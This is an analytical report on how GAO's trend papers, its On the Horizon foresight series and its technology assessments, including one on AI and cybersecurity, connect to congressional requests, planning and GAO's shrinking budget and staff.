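GAO staff investigate a trend only when it becomes the subject of an audit or other work. Most of that work starts in Congress, so a trend paper usually has to interest lawmakers or their aides before it can change what GAO investigates.

### How GAO's work begins

Congress can order a study, which GAO calls a mandate, in a law or in a committee report on a bill. Committees can also request a study by letter, and the Comptroller General can start one on the agency's own authority. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, Brown (2026) told senators that mandates and requests consistently take up at least 95 percent of GAO's resources. Mandates account for about half of the work under way, and GAO gives them the highest priority.

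GAO can act on a trend most directly by starting work under its own authority, which lets it decide alone but covers at most 5 percent of its resources. Otherwise someone in Congress has to take up the subject, which GAO can encourage in conversation. According to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), the leaders of its science team and its Chief Scientist met with 15 committees, six members of Congress and the staff of 39 members in fiscal years 2023 and 2024, partly to exchange ideas for future reports. An idea from one of these meetings could lead to a request letter months later, and outsiders could not tell where the idea started.

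It is hard to tell whether GAO's trend work prompted a particular request from Congress. On March 17, 2026, for example, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) asked GAO how AI has changed violent extremists' ability to carry out terrorist activities, how law enforcement and intelligence agencies have adapted, and how those agencies work with technology companies. GAO had raised both extremism and the illicit use of AI in its 2022 paper on digital security, but by 2026 lawmakers had many other reasons to worry about extremists using AI.

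### From a trend to planned work

GAO turns its broad goals into planned work in the Key Efforts volume. GAO says the volume reflects its expected work and the priorities of Congress, and that it consults Congress when setting that work. Several of the 2022 entries share a topic with a trend paper.

| 2022 trend paper | Related entry in the Key Efforts |
|---|---|
| Global supply chains | Assess how well agencies understand and manage the global supplier base, and efforts to strengthen domestic suppliers |
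| How and where people work | Evaluate the effect of technology and automation on the workforce and the skills people need |
| Online learning | Evaluate federal support for learning at a distance |
| Innovation economy | Evaluate federal support for competitiveness, for example through manufacturing and technology transfer |
| Security in a digital world | Assess efforts to develop a federal strategy for securing technologies such as AI and quantum computing |

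Each of these entries is a line or two under a performance goal. None names a trend paper or explains why GAO chose the work. GAO may have planned the work because of the trend, or its experts may have drawn on the same knowledge for both volumes.

GAO can plan work on a subject without a trend paper about it. For example, it left quantum computing out of the 2022 trend volume but included the technology's security risks in the Key Efforts. It later recommended that the National Cyber Director take the lead in coordinating a national strategy against the quantum threat to cybersecurity.

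The Key Efforts are a fairly good guide to what GAO later publishes. In 2022 GAO planned technology assessments on subjects including precision agriculture, regenerative medicine, large-scale energy storage and the use of AI to forecast wildfires. These four appear in the list of assessments that Brown gave the Senate in April 2026, but two other planned subjects, space-based weapons and the use of AI to study opioid overdoses, do not. Some of the entries probably described work already in progress. For instance, GAO published its assessment of the effects of satellite constellations only six months after the plan.

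Brown also said that GAO identifies congressional priorities through its contacts with lawmakers and its strategic planning. It used these to choose five areas for fiscal year 2027: fraud and waste, national security, emerging science and technology, cybersecurity, and health care spending. This is the clearest statement that planning affects which audits GAO does. However, the five areas are so broad and well established that GAO would probably have chosen them without any trend papers.

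### On the Horizon

In the 2022 Key Efforts, GAO said the Center for Strategic Foresight would develop new products on emerging issues. In November 2024, GAO published the first *On the Horizon*, a paper on three technologies that could develop significantly within about ten years. Sanford and GAO's Chief Scientist, Sterling Thomas, signed the foreword.

GAO explained its method more fully than it had in the 2022 trend papers. Its scientists and engineers looked for technologies that were maturing quickly but had not yet attracted much public attention. They reviewed the scientific literature, interviewed five experts, and consulted others, including the Center's fellows. They then considered each technology under five headings, which GAO calls STEER: social, technological, environmental, economic and regulatory. GAO decided against counting how often a term appears in publications over time,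 a common way to find trends, because it works less well for technologies still ten years from maturity.

| Technology | Situation in 2024 | What GAO suggested policymakers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Gene editing to treat or prevent disease | The United States had approved one therapy, for sickle cell disease, at $2.2 million per patient | Whether to streamline approval of treatments whose effects patients cannot pass on to their children; how pricing and insurance work |
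| Making semiconductor crystals in space | Crystals grown in space had fewer defects, but launches and factories were expensive | Whether the industry needs a licensing framework, public investment or shared infrastructure |
| Biodegradable bioplastics | Bioplastics of all kinds made up about 0.5 percent of plastic production | Clearer labels and better consumer education about disposal |

GAO also described three possible futures for gene editing, in which treatments have limited, some or wide availability. This is close to the scenario work that its 2022 trend papers lacked.

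Five interviews across three technologies is thin support. For example, GAO relied on a single expert for the claim that manufacturing in space could get semiconductors to market faster, which is surprising because they would have to travel to orbit and back. The suggestions are also very cautious. GAO typically wrote that policymakers "may consider whether" they needed a new policy, so a committee could follow the advice without acting.

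The second edition, published in April 2026, covers neural implants that enhance human abilities, general-purpose robots, and the removal of debris from orbit. GAO interviewed 11 experts for this edition. It wrote scenarios for each technology and drew implications and policy suggestions from those scenarios.

Some of the newer suggestions are more specific. Under the Outer Space Treaty, a country is responsible for the objects it launches, so a company that wants to remove a piece of debris of unknown origin does not know whose permission it needs. GAO suggested that policymakers could support research into whether a "notice-and-wait" procedure would be legal, a question a committee could take up in a hearing. The company would announce its plan to remove the piece, wait for a fixed period and, if no country objected, assume it had permission.

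The Center seems to have had a smaller role in the second edition. Thomas signed the foreword alone, and GAO mentions specialists inside the agency but not the fellows when explaining how it identified the trends. The Center may still have helped in ways GAO did not mention. *Science and Technology Trends (2025)*, a project entry from the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA) network, describes the paper as the second GAO trends report to use foresight.

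### Technology assessments and the Polaris Council

GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team does some of the work of the former Office of Technology Assessment, which studied new technologies for lawmakers until Congress cut off its funding in fiscal year 1996. GAO began doing similar studies in 2002 and set up the team in January 2019. GAO reports that the team grew from 49 people in 2019 to 166 at the end of fiscal year 2024.

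In a technology assessment, GAO offers policy options for lawmakers, agencies or companies to choose from, whereas in an audit it recommends a particular action. Federal agencies and outside experts review each assessment before GAO publishes it. GAO issued 32 assessments between 2019 and early 2025.

A trend can influence this work more easily than it can influence an audit, because GAO often starts assessments on its own initiative to serve several committees at once. Its 2023 assessment of fusion energy, for example, was for four committees and eight other members of Congress who had expressed interest.

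The Polaris Council advises the team on both technology assessments and foresight. Its 23 members are senior figures in universities, companies and civil society, and they meet three times a year. After hearing from them, GAO made its policy options more specific and began to name the policymakers who could carry out each one. The council is separate from the fellows who advise the Center.

The clearest documented link between the assessments and GAO's trend work is in its 2026 chapter on neural implants, whose notes repeatedly cite GAO's December 2024 assessment of brain-computer interfaces. GAO had already studied the medical uses of the technology, and in the chapter it asked what might happen if healthy people adopted it.

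### The assessment of AI and cybersecurity

On November 20, 2026, GAO published its assessment of AI and cybersecurity, a subject it had raised in the 2022 trend papers. GAO found that AI helps attackers write convincing fraudulent messages, make deepfakes, and attack faster and on a larger scale. More recently, attackers have used AI agents, which can carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords. In another case, reported that June, attackers used AI agents to test malicious code against different security products.

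Defenders use AI too, for example to search source code for weaknesses and to examine large amounts of network traffic. But they have no widely accepted way to measure how good a generative AI system is at attack or defense. GAO offered 16 policy options under four goals. These include requiring a person to authorize any important action that an AI security tool initiates, and keeping a simpler, predictable system ready in case the AI fails.

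It is unclear who asked for the assessment, because GAO addressed it to "congressional addressees" and does not name a requester in its summary. GAO may have started the work itself, as it often does with technology assessments. EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity* gives May 2026 as the start date, but Brown's April list already included the assessment.

The only connection with the trend papers is a shared subject. GAO says it drew the policy goals from executive orders, national strategies, federal laws, its own High Risk List of the federal programs and operations most in need of attention, and other sources. It does not mention the trend papers in this summary. The closest match in GAO's planning is the 2022 key effort on securing emerging technologies, but that too matches only in subject. By 2026 cyberattacks using AI were a prominent problem, and GAO had been auditing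 federal cybersecurity for decades, so it would very likely have done this assessment even without the 2022 paper.

### Evidence of influence

GAO can trace much of its influence on Congress. For example, it recommended that Congress let the Social Security Administration share its full file of deaths with the Treasury, so that the government would stop paying people who had died. Congress allowed this for three years. In the first year, according to Brown, the Treasury identified, prevented or recovered $109 million in payment errors, and Congress then made the arrangement permanent.

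Little in a trend paper can be tracked this way because GAO seldom recommends a specific action in one. Without a recommendation, no agency has to respond and no one can record whether it complied. Brown reported that members of Congress and witnesses cited GAO's work in more than 185 hearings in fiscal year 2025, not counting hearings where GAO testified. That figure covers all of GAO's work, and Brown did not say how many of the citations, if any, were to trend papers.

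GAO later published separate work on all five technologies in its 2018 science trend paper. It published a paper on the gene-editing tool CRISPR in 2020 and assessments of quantum computing in 2021, blockchain in 2022 and brain-computer interfaces in 2024. It has also issued more than 60 publications on AI since 2018. This suggests that GAO chose subjects that went on to matter to its work. But the trend paper may not have led to the later work, since all five were already among the most discussed technologies of the time.

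Advising lawmakers may be a more important route, although little of it is on the public record. In 2023 and 2024, GAO experts commented on 17 draft bills for eight committees and aides to five members, including bills on federal purchases of AI and training in quantum cybersecurity. In one case, they advised committee staff on several AI bills for six months, sometimes answering within a day. An expert who has followed a technology for years can give useful advice that quickly, so scanning for trends may help Congress even if no aide reads a trend paper.

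Congress has shown some interest in the scanning itself. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises governments, examined six kinds of scientific support for Congress and found gaps in four, the largest in horizon scanning. In a committee report on the fiscal year 2025 budget, the House told GAO to explain what it had done about the gaps. GAO answered that it had "substantially closed" them, and pointed to *On the Horizon*, its Innovation Lab and the Polaris Council. This is GAO's own assessment, and it had published only one edition of *On the Horizon* at the time.

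GAO's wider record partly justifies its caution. Brown put the financial benefits of its work in fiscal year 2025 at $62.7 billion, about 77 times its appropriation, and said that the spending bills for 2026 contained more than 30 provisions based on its findings. GAO needs the trust of lawmakers in both parties to achieve such results, and a bold forecast that turned out wrong could weaken that trust. These benefits are good evidence that Congress listens to GAO, but nearly all of them come from audits with specific recommendations, so they show very little about whether it listens to GAO about the future.

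### Money and staff

GAO has to do this work with fewer people. For fiscal year 2026 it asked for $933 million, partly to rebuild its staff and expand its work on science and technology, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Wants 15% Budget Jump for Staff, Adds Fraud, Cyber Work*. Congress gave it about $812 million, the same as the year before. House lawmakers had tried to cut its funding nearly in half, according to Roll Call's *Legislative Branch hearing sidesteps last year's drama* (2026).

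GAO requested $860 million for fiscal year 2027, an increase of 5.9 percent. Even with that money, it planned to shrink to the equivalent of 3,210 full-time staff, about 365 (10.2 percent) fewer than at the end of fiscal year 2024. Brown explained that GAO's budget had been flat since 2024 while pay, health insurance and other costs kept rising.

The cuts have also affected GAO's technology staff. An official working to modernize GAO's internal IT told FedScoop that workforce changes had "a strong impact", but that teams had stayed focused on supporting Congress. The science team had planned to grow to 175 people by the end of fiscal year 2025 if Congress funded the expansion.

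GAO hopes that AI will make up for some of the losses. Congress writes hundreds of requirements for GAO studies into bills and reports each year, and staff used to search these documents for key terms to find them. Since 2024, an AI tool has done most of this work. GAO (2026) lists strategic foresight and horizon scanning in its AI strategy among the strengths it can build on.

Foresight work is still vulnerable when money is short. GAO has to carry out mandates, and it puts requests from Congress ahead of work it starts itself, so a trend paper or an assessment that no committee asked for is the easiest to postpone.
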